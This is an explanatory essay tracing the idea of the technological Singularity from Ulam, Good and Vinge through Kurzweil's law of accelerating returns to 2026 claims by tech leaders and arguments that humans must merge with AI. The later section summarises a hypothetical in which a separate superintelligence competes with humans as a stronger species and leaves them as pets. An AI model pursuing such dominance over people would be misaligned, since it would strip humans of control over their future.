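# The Technological Singularity and the merging of humans and machines

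## What the Singularity is and what merging with machines could mean

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast for people to foresee or follow. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century, and for decades few people outside mathematics, computer science and science fiction took much notice of it. Some people who took an interest expected machines to leave humans behind, while others expected humans to keep up by joining their own thinking to that of machines. People call this a merger, a word that covers arrangements as different as carrying a phone and copying a brain into a computer.

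### From von Neumann to Vinge

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, a pioneer of the modern computer. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. To the two men this seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Both knew the term from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase of the conversation doesn't mention thinking machines.

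The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the Singularity in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

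A machine may be able to design a better one without the process running away, so Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. Suppose each improvement leads to r further improvements on average. The total, counting the first, is then 1 + r + r² + …, which comes to 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. The process keeps going only if r is 1 or more. If it does keep going, and the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of redesigns fits within two years, and progress has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Physical limits would stop the series somewhere, but we can't tell where from Good's argument.

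Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word. He used it in a 1983 magazine piece and then at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper quoted both Ulam and Good, but Vinge thought neither went far enough. In his view, von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. He thought Good had foreseen the runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

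Vinge argues that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads by asking "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster than humans do would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Vinge called the moment when this happens the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

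He saw four ways to get there. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks might wake up, together with their users, as a single superhuman entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

All of these except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the previous decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave a range because Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making thirty-year forecasts for thirty years. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge described, most participants accepted an estimate that computers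 would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if the minority was right, there might never be a Singularity. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s, and people would enjoy what looked like a golden age, but greater-than-human intelligence would never emerge.

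### Why Vinge thought amplification might be easier

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean raising human ability with machines. He wanted people to take it as seriously as the separate machine mind that most of them picture when they talk about superhuman intelligence. The idea was already old when he wrote, since the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had discussed amplifying intelligence in 1956. In 1960, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider looked forward to a "symbiosis" in which brains and computers would work together very closely. Douglas Engelbart built working computer systems based on similar ideas during the 1960s.

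Vinge also claimed that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Someone who amplifies a human mind starts with one that works, while an AI researcher must first find out what a mind is and then build all of it into a machine. He thought amplification was already under way, mostly unnoticed by the people doing it. As an example, he said that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. The only precedents he offered were biological conjectures, including that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals.

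Vinge's proposals were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams made up of a human and a computer, and he wanted decision software that took guidance from its users as well as giving it. He also considered direct links to the brain. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely, and engineers would need to know the fine structure of vision. He expected it to be much harder to add a fast channel to the brain's existing paths. His best idea was to have the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

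The easier route of amplifying human intelligence is not necessarily safer than building a machine mind. Vinge hoped it would prove clearly safer, since humans would take part in whatever came next, but he admitted that he could not show it. One of his reviewers objected that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself worried that millions of years of deadly competition had shaped human nature, so a mind built from scratch might be gentler than an enhanced person. He still thought the best possible outcome was for humans to become their own successors.

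### Three meanings of one word

Writers since Vinge have used "Singularity" for at least three different things, and people often slide from one to another within a single argument.

One meaning of "Singularity" is accelerating change. Each improvement in technology helps people make the next ones, so the pace keeps rising. Von Neumann's remark fits this meaning, as does much of the work of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who projects trends decades ahead. This meaning doesn't require machines to be smarter than people. Vinge didn't count such a case as a Singularity. He wrote that without superhuman minds, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

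In another sense, the Singularity is a point beyond which prediction fails, because nobody can work out what a much greater intellect will do without having that intellect. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers felt this early, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their careful extrapolations led to it soon. Vinge did not think faster thinking alone would produce this effect. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. He called mere speed "weak" superhumanity, and used "strong" superhumanity for minds that differ from ours as ours do from the dog's.

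The remaining meaning is Good's intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines. This is a claim about a cause, so its truth depends on whether each round of improvement leads to enough further improvement, not on how the rest of society is affected.

The three need not occur together. Businesses and laboratories might speed up for decades while their machines remain ordinary tools, which would be acceleration without an intelligence explosion. A single new kind of mind could make the future impossible to predict even if it never improved itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that the definitions contradict one another more than they support one another. Kurzweil extends a smooth curve past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so he is forecasting the same period that Vinge thought nobody could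 forecast.

None of these meanings includes merger. Good's intelligence explosion leaves people behind and doesn't depend on their joining with machines. If the Singularity is a horizon, any relationship between humans and machines could lie beyond it, and accelerating change could happen with or without merger. Only two of Vinge's four routes unite people with machines, the network that becomes superhumanly intelligent together with its users and the intimate human-computer interface. The other two are a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent on its own and the biological improvement of the human brain. Kurzweil made merger central, in a version where people transcend the limits of their biological bodies and brains.

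### Four forms of merger

A merger, in the broad sense, is any lasting union of human and machine thinking. Four forms recur in the literature, and an argument for or against one often does not apply to the others.

The mildest form of merging is the constant use of outside tools. Someone who asks an AI system on a phone to draft each letter, choose each route and settle each argument does part of their thinking outside their head. Their body is unchanged and they can still put the phone down, though this may become harder every year. People disagree about whether this counts as merging.

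A brain-computer interface connects a brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Vinge's stroke patient, who spells out words through electrodes instead of picking them from a menu, uses one. Because the machine connects directly to the nervous system, it also raises medical questions, including how risky the surgery is, how much information gets through, and who maintains the device.

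Uploading means copying the working of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society in which scanned human brains live as software. An upload has no biological parts, and the same scan could in principle run twice, which raises a problem about identity that phones and electrodes do not.

The last form is a society in which humans and machines depend on each other, even if no one has an implant. In 1993, Vinge gave the example of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where administrators traded advice. He thought the computer systems of the day were so complex that they would break down without it. The administrators who kept the machines running depended on those machines to reach one another. This kind of merging can happen without anyone choosing it, and it would still include people who decline every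 implant.

### What people meant in 2026

In 2026 several prominent technologists said that the Singularity had begun or was close. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, gathered their statements for *Fortune* and concluded that whether it has begun may be a matter of interpretation. Under the meanings given above, the statements hardly describe the same event.

The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors in August that it had decided the Singularity began on January 1. Its founders, Patrick and John Collison, conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and distanced themselves from people who attach millenarian forecasts to it. They wrote that they had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge rise in the rate at which people start new firms. Primack and Lawler (2026) published the letter in full in *Stripe says "the singularity"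 has begun*. Stripe told Kahn that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, incorporations through its Atlas service more than doubled, and the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage. This is accelerating change in business formation, but it is not a Singularity by Vinge's standard. The growth is also concentrated in one-person firms, which had risen 20% since 2025 while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat, according to a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US census data that Kahn cited.

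Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), which quotes him, explains the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, but none of the remarks in the report mentions self-improvement. 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which Altman describes progress as gradual rather than explosive, with scientists already two to three times as productive and no single moment that felt like a tipping point. He is again describing accelerating change on a steep curve, and he expects superintelligence to arrive steadily.

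Elon Musk has used the word most freely. He said in January that "we have entered the singularity" and repeated the claim in July. 新智元 linked the July statement to a list of recent AI feats circulating online, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. According to a Ticker News item that a forum user reposted (srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*), Musk welcomed people to the Singularity twice on November 22, once for a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software and once for the arrival of "unequivocal super intelligence". Only the second use is close to what Vinge meant, since the first refers to an improvement in a product.

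Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most careful version of the idea in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) defined the Singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so drastically that humans struggle to keep up, and quoted Vinge in support. For half a century, most countries have employed more researchers while each of them produced less, as if ideas were getting harder to find. AI systems that can do research themselves would change that, he argued. As evidence that they can, he pointed to proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He added that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

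Clark's definition, like Vinge's, involves rapid change, but it doesn't require that greater-than-human minds cause it. He also spoke of "the first signs" of AI doing frontier science, which are better evidence that something has started than of where it leads. Clark acknowledged that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told a Stanford podcast that humanity was "in the foothills" of the Singularity, stopping short of saying it had arrived. His forecasts concern artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reported that between June and October he shortened his estimate of when it would arrive from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. He expects it to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, or a century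 of change in a decade. Estimating the size and speed of the change conflicts with the idea of the Singularity as a horizon beyond which nothing can be forecast.

The claim also has adherents who do not run AI companies. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quoted the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote in September that the Singularity had started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads the dishwasher, but he does not expect ever again to prove a theorem because anyone needs him to. He imagined sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years, and thought his younger self would have called it the beginning of a Singularity. This test measures how surprising events are, but leaves open which of the three meanings they satisfy. Aaronson's outlook is still bleaker than Vinge's hope that teams of humans and computers would outdo either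 alone, because he expects the computers to manage without him.

Nobody in this group defined the Singularity in terms of humans merging with machines. But Kahn noted that two of them, Musk and Altman, have talked on other occasions about an eventual need for humans to merge with computers, as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines.

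## Kurzweil's case for merger as the next stage of evolution

The most detailed case for merger comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on machines that read print aloud and on speech-recognition software before he became famous for his forecasts. He recalls in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) that he began tracking technology trends in the 1970s because most inventions failed due to bad timing, and he needed to know what technology would exist by the time his own were ready. Those trends led him to argue that human technology continues biological evolution, and that the joining of human thought with machines is evolution's next stage.

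### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil begins by arguing that nearly everyone underestimates how much will change in the coming decades. People expect change to continue at about the pace they are used to, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. In one of his examples, biochemists in 1990 had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and skeptics expected the whole job to take a century or more. But if output doubles every year, the total after n years is (2ⁿ − 1) ten-thousandths, which passes the whole genome in the fourteenth year. The project took slightly less than the fifteen years planned.

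In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that this kind of growth is normal because evolution uses the results of one stage to produce the next, so each stage starts with better tools than the one before. He gave computers as an example in his contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004). Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2004 they used computers that worked out many details of the next generation's design. People also put more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises.

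A small model in the 2001 essay makes this more exact. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help people learn more. Together these give dW/dt = kW. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so this is ordinary doubling at fixed intervals. Now let total spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too. Knowledge then accumulates at the rate dW/dt = kNW, and because N keeps rising, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil calls this a double exponential. (The last formula he prints has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, which is slower. But his equations do lead to a double exponential, and the curve he fits to the data is one.)

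Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology can sustain exponential growth. Each one follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, and then leveling off as the method nears its limits. He claims that a new method then takes over, so that the S-curves join into a continuing exponential. Computing had already changed methods four times by 2001, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the growth.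 This handover is the weakest part of his law. He can point to the four past changes and to the better tools that inventors have each time, but neither guarantees that a successor will be ready when the old method stalls.

Kurzweil has a better answer to the objection that he underestimates the brain. He puts its capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, his curve for computing power reaches it only about nine years later. If it is a billion times higher, the delay is about 24 years. Even a large error in his estimate would therefore not change the date much, provided that the curve holds.

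### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil's best-known figure applies the law to technology as a whole. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He gives only the total, but a short sum reproduces it. Count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then yields 10 × 2 years of progress, the second 10 × 4, and the tenth 10 × 1,024, so the century yields

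10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years.

The same method gives his claim that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years (20 + 40, plus half of 80). It also gives, when applied backward, his 2005 estimate that the whole twentieth century equaled about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate. Counting each decade at its starting rate instead would halve the total to 10,230, so the figure is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

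Kurzweil's unit of progress is a bigger problem than his calculation. He measures the rate of progress by how long a "paradigm shift", or fundamental change of approach, takes. Someone has to decide which changes qualify as fundamental, whereas computations per dollar are easy to count.

### Six epochs

In 2005 Kurzweil placed the law within a history of the universe that he divided into six epochs. In his account, information takes a new form in each epoch, which evolution builds from the products of the previous one.

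| Epoch | Where the information is | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | DNA |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons | Technology |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Machines that master the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human intelligence combined with machines | A mostly nonbiological intelligence that spreads beyond Earth |
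| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy reorganized for computing | The end point of his scheme |

The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. To show that the pace of change has kept rising in the lead-up to it, Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web against the time that passed before the next one. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line. To guard against picking events that fit the line, he repeats the exercise with fifteen lists of key events, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*'s and the astronomer Carl Sagan's. The line gets thicker because the lists disagree about dates, but the trend remains.

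The scheme fits merger and a future of machines without humans equally well. Merger looks like one more step in a very old process. Brains did not do away with DNA, and technology has not done away with brains, so one might expect the next stage to include humans. But machines that drew on human intelligence and then developed without humans would also be a new stage built from the products of the last one. Kurzweil therefore needs further reasons to expect that people will be part of the next stage.

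### Why merger and not replacement

Kurzweil argues for merger partly because brains and machines have different strengths. A brain has about 100 trillion connections working in parallel, which makes it very good at recognizing patterns, but each connection is slow. Signals travel at about 100 meters per second in a brain and close to 300 million meters per second in a machine. Machines can also store billions of facts exactly and copy what they learn to other machines. Kurzweil and his colleagues spent years training a research computer to recognize continuous speech, but any other computer could then load the trained patterns in seconds, whereas a person who has learned French can't copy that knowledge to someone else. A mind with both sets of strengths would outperform a brain or a machine alone, much as Vinge hoped that teams of humans and computers would.

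Kurzweil argues that people with machine intelligence in their heads would eventually think mostly with the machine part, because it would keep growing while the biological part stayed the same size. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second and expected this figure to hardly change. Machine computing was still millions of times smaller in 2001, but he expected it to overtake the human total before 2030.

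Merger also helps Kurzweil answer some critics of the law, who argue that acceleration will have to stop once change becomes too fast for people to follow. He agrees that people who stay as they are won't keep up, but he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. One year would be like a millennium to them, and among the first things they would invent is a way to become more intelligent still. If they came to think a million times faster, an hour would give them over a century of working time. The thought experiment shows what humans would need to become to take part in such rapid change, but not that they have to take part, since machines alone could also keep up that pace.

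The strongest link between growing machine power and merger is commercial. Kurzweil expects merger to come from millions of small advances, each of which somebody pays for because it is useful, rather than from a collective decision. At his own speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last, and he couldn't even give away a version that was two generations old. Patients already had implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease when he wrote the essay. To stop the process, he argues, people "would have to repeal capitalism". This explains well why people keep buying better tools, but it is less convincing about why a healthy person would first let one into the brain, which is a larger step than replacing old software.

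### Linking the cortex to the cloud

Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines mainly through brain-computer interfaces, although he expects uploaded minds as well. In 2001 and 2005 he described an interface made of nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, settle beside neurons, and communicate with one another wirelessly. They could detect when a neuron fires, make it fire or stop it from firing, and so create connections that the brain never had. People would swallow or inject them, without surgery, and could order them to leave. As evidence that electronics can exchange signals with neurons without touching them, Kurzweil cited scientists at the Max Planck Institute who had controlled a living leech's movements from a computer. He thought the only remaining obstacles were the size and cost of the devices,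 and expected both to be solved by about 2030.

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil moves the machine half of the merged mind to the cloud, meaning computers in remote data centers. He expects devices in the 2030s to connect the cloud to the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which has the biggest role in higher thought. Simulated neurons in the cloud would act as further layers on top of the biological ones. Digital circuits run at several billion cycles per second, against several hundred for neurons, and data centers aren't limited by the size of the skull.

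Kurzweil's account of artificial neural networks suggests why he cares so much about layers. In 1964, while still in high school, he visited the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who had built a one-layer network called the Perceptron that recognized printed letters. It still worked when Kurzweil covered part of a letter, but often failed when he changed the size or font. Rosenblatt told him that feeding the output into further layers would fix this, because each layer would respond to something more general than the last. Rosenblatt died before he could test this, but networks with many layers later produced the AI advances of the 2010s and 2020s. Kurzweil thinks that extra layers would similarly give people access to ideas more abstract than any a human brain can now hold.

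He admits that nobody can say in advance what those ideas would be. His opening chapters give few details of the connection itself, beyond saying that advanced AI will help to engineer it and that nanotechnology will eventually make it possible. The law is mainly about whether computing will be cheap enough to make the connection worthwhile, which is a separate question from whether anyone can build it.

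### What he expects in 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil has forecast since 1999 that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with humans and try to tell which is which. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he considers much harder than the usual ones. He expects that by the time a machine passes, machines will far exceed the best humans in most fields, because a machine would have to hide much of what it can do to pass. Judges would recognize one that solved every math problem instantly. In his scheme, passing the test brings humanity into the fifth epoch.

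Kurzweil expects the link to the cloud to follow in the 2030s, when the nonbiological part of people's minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 they will have extended their minds "many millions-fold", which he calls the Singularity. He uses the word as a metaphor for a change too large to comprehend with present intelligence. In his account, growth stays finite, and people adapt to it because their understanding grows at the same time.

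A quantity that doubles every year for 20 years grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is where a figure like a million comes from. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. By 2024 Kurzweil put it at about sixteen months, which gives only 15 doublings in 20 years and a 32,768-fold gain. His forecast can still hold because he has the machine part start well ahead. Going from thousands to millions takes another ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years, so people would need their cloud connection by about 2032. All of these figures measure computing capacity. Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that hardware is necessary for intelligence but doesn't produce it, so a million times the computing power needn't make anyone a million times more intelligent.

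In September 2026, Kurzweil still predicted that the first milestone would arrive in 2029 and that merging with machines would increase human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

### What changed between the two books

Kurzweil has kept his predicted dates but changed the figures behind them and how he expects to get there. In 2005 he described the power of information technology as doubling "about every year" and expected the growth rate to keep rising. By 2024 he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the earlier book came out. That matches a doubling every sixteen months, whereas doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have given a factor of 262,144. In 2001 he also stressed that his data bent upward even on a logarithmic scale,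 but in the 2024 book he describes the long-term trend on such a scale as a roughly straight line, which means plain exponential growth.

His prediction for 2045 has also varied. He now talks about a millionfold gain in intelligence, but *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with the intelligence they have created. A billionfold gain takes about thirty doublings, ten more than a millionfold gain.

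The largest change is in how machines become intelligent. In 2005 Kurzweil relied on reverse engineering the brain. He expected scanners to reveal how each region works, and researchers to have software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By 2024 the leading systems were large neural networks that had learned from huge amounts of data, and he credited their success to cheap computing and many layers. He still compares them with the neocortex, but nobody had to map a human brain to build them. This strengthens his forecast for 2029 but weakens the one for 2045. In the older plan, building intelligent machines would also have produced much of the knowledge needed to connect them to a brain, but AI has advanced without most of that knowledge.

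He also gives more space to the people who may lose out. The 2005 book covers work in about four pages, while the 2024 sequel has a forty-page chapter on it, where he accepts that many workers "will feel the sting of economic disruption". He warns in both books that the same technologies could end in catastrophe. He writes in the sequel's introduction that life in 2045 will be profoundly better if people meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and that their survival is in question if they fail.

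### The life he promises

Most of what Kurzweil promises from the Singularity is utopian, beginning with much longer lives, although he wrote in 2005 that it would be "neither utopian nor dystopian". He expects biotechnology to slow aging and nanobots to reverse what remains of it, so that people can live as long as they want. He distinguishes this from living forever, since they may choose to stop. In 2001 he thought medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year within ten years. Hopewell (2026) reported in June, in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, that Kurzweil now thinks aging could become reversible within about a decade.

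People could eventually outlast their bodies as well. Kurzweil compares a mind to the files on a computer, which their owner copies to a new machine when the old one wears out. At present the files of a human life are lost with the hardware. A person who existed as software would survive as long as someone kept the backups current and in a format that machines could still read, which he admits takes some diligence. (He also admits to doubts about whether a copy of him would really be him.)

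Kurzweil expects merger to expand experience as well as thought. Nanobots could block the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin and replace them with others, creating a virtual reality that feels entirely real. People could meet there in whatever bodies they liked. Some would broadcast everything they sensed and felt, so that others could live through it or replay it years later. Kurzweil also expects creativity and art to grow along with intelligence. In a 2024 interview he compared the change to a deaf person hearing a beautiful symphony for the first time, apparently to say that people can't yet know what they are missing.

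He also expects an end to material want. In 2005 he forecast that by the 2020s, devices based on nanotechnology would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. This is his answer to the worry that people who live much longer will exhaust the planet's resources. He thinks those who worry about this take longer lives into account but assume everything else will stay the same.

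Some people will refuse to merge with machines, and Kurzweil voices their doubts through a character called Molly, who argues with him in dialogues between the chapters. A machine intelligence from 2048 assures her that if she remains as she is, it will serve her devotedly and treat her biological heritage with reverence. "I'll be your revered pet," she replies. Kurzweil answers that keeping her biological would take almost none of the new civilization's resources, because the entire biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. He is probably right that it would have enough to look after her, but this doesn't address her complaint about who would be in charge.

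### Why he thinks the result is still human

Kurzweil expects that by the end of the century, the nonbiological part of human intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided brain. Other writers call a being "posthuman" if it descends from humans but differs too much from them to be called human. Kurzweil, however, insists that civilization "will remain human" and will even exemplify what people value in humanity better than it does today.

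Kurzweil gives two arguments for this. The first is that people made the machines, often on the model of their own brains, so machine intelligence belongs to a civilization that already consists of humans and machines. But descent alone doesn't determine what something is, since humans descend from creatures that weren't human.

Kurzweil's other argument rests on his definition of humans. In 2005 he defined them by their drive to extend their physical and mental reach beyond their current limits. People wrote things down when their memories fell short and built computers when they could not calculate fast enough. By that definition, adding layers to the cortex in the cloud would continue what people have always done, and a person who refused every extension would be the exception. He put it more bluntly in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026): "We expand how we think. That's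 the definition of humans." He said that people have already put language into machines, and that this counts as an expansion of who they are because they did it themselves. The article introduces him as an adviser to Subsense, a company that develops brain-computer interfaces.

Kurzweil is right that people have always extended themselves with tools, but defining humans by this trait makes his conclusion too easy to reach. If extending one's reach is what makes someone human, then no extension could make a person less human, however little of the original remained. The definition gives people who think being human also depends on having a body, or on growing old, no reason to change their minds.

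## The argument that people must merge to keep up with AI

Kurzweil recommends merger mainly for what it would give people. Other technologists, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, recommend it because they expect people who stay separate from AI to lose control of the future, and perhaps to end up as something like pets. Altman and Musk each helped to found a company that builds AI and another that develops brain-computer interfaces (Merge Labs and Neuralink, respectively), so they have a stake in both AI and the remedy they propose for its dangers.

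The argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field.
2. A superintelligence that stays separate from people will act as a stronger species and compete with them.
3. If people join with it, there will be only one side, and so no conflict.
4. The technology for joining can be ready in time.

The conclusion that people should merge with AI also assumes that nothing safer or cheaper would prevent the conflict. For example, engineers might build machines that don't compete with people, or governments might stop machines from getting too far ahead.

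### Altman's two outcomes

Altman made the case in *The Merge* (2017), two years after he cofounded OpenAI. He thought superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces would all happen unless people destroyed themselves first. "This probably cannot be stopped," he wrote, because scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics allow them.

His reason for merging was that two species come into conflict when both want something that only one can have, in this case to be "the dominant species on the planet and beyond". He preferred "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", so he considered a merge "probably our best-case scenario".

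Altman guessed that people could either work out what a successful merge looks like or be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed.) He left out a future in which AI remains a tool.

He also claimed that the merge had begun a few years earlier, with phones directing what people did and when, social media feeds determining how they felt, and search engines determining what they thought. He called this co-evolution, because the algorithms changed people, who then improved the algorithms. His idea of merging ranged from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Most guesses he heard in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. He expected it sooner than most people did, because computer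 hardware and the number of smart people working on AI were both growing exponentially.

### Musk and the slow channel

At a technology conference in 2016, Musk said that even friendly AI would leave people so far behind that they would be like house cats, and he suggested adding a digital layer to the brain. He repeated the warning when Neuralink first presented its work in 2019, and said that a fast enough interface would give people the option of going along with AI.

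In Musk's view, people with phones already have a digital extension of themselves, but the connection between it and the brain is too slow. People take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, by speaking or typing. In 2017 he estimated that people type on a phone at about 10 bits per second, while computers communicate at a trillion. At those rates, a person would need over 3,000 years to type what a computer sends in one second.

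Musk's figure for people is about right. Someone who types 40 words a minute, at six characters per word including the space, produces four characters a second. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, so typing conveys about 4 bits per second, and speech at 150 words a minute conveys about 15. But the comparison only shows that people send information slowly. To keep up with AI, they would also have to think faster or let the machine do more of the thinking.

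### Buterin on agency and Ball on keeping up

Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that merging with machines could keep people in charge of decisions. He thought someone would eventually build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, unless a world government could detect and stop every small group that tried. He also thought people using tools with their hands could not compete with such an AI. He therefore proposed brain-computer interfaces as a first step, possibly followed by improved brains and uploaded minds. This seemed to him the most natural route to a future with superintelligence in which people are more than pets.

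Buterin's best point is that faster interfaces would reduce the incentive to let machines plan alone. People hand planning over to a machine partly because consulting them is slow, and a machine that plans alone may do something nobody wanted. Interfaces could cut each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. For a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a two-second wait is equivalent to 33 minutes of human time, while a ten-millisecond wait is equivalent to ten seconds. Keeping a human in the loop would then sacrifice much less speed. This works well for quick judgments, but if a person needs an hour to think through a decision, the machine still waits an hour.

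Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, took up Altman's argument in an essay on his site Hyperdimensional in early 2024. He expected everyone to have a personal AI assistant, then the equivalent of a company of ten people, then of a hundred, then of a thousand. Each person would direct a vast organization whose parts interacted in ways nobody followed in detail. He wrote that augmenting our brains is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up". He admitted that nobody knows whether it will work, but thought people may lose their primacy if they don't try.

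Ball has a milder merge in mind than Musk does. He compares it to writing, which let people look at their own thoughts and so build longer chains of reasoning. He focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that might one day read the brain's electrical activity through the skin. The signal is crude, but AI is good at extracting meaning from such signals. An assistant with enough of this data might state what a user wants better than the user could, and draw on skills that people have but can't put into words. He even allows that a better user interface might be enough.

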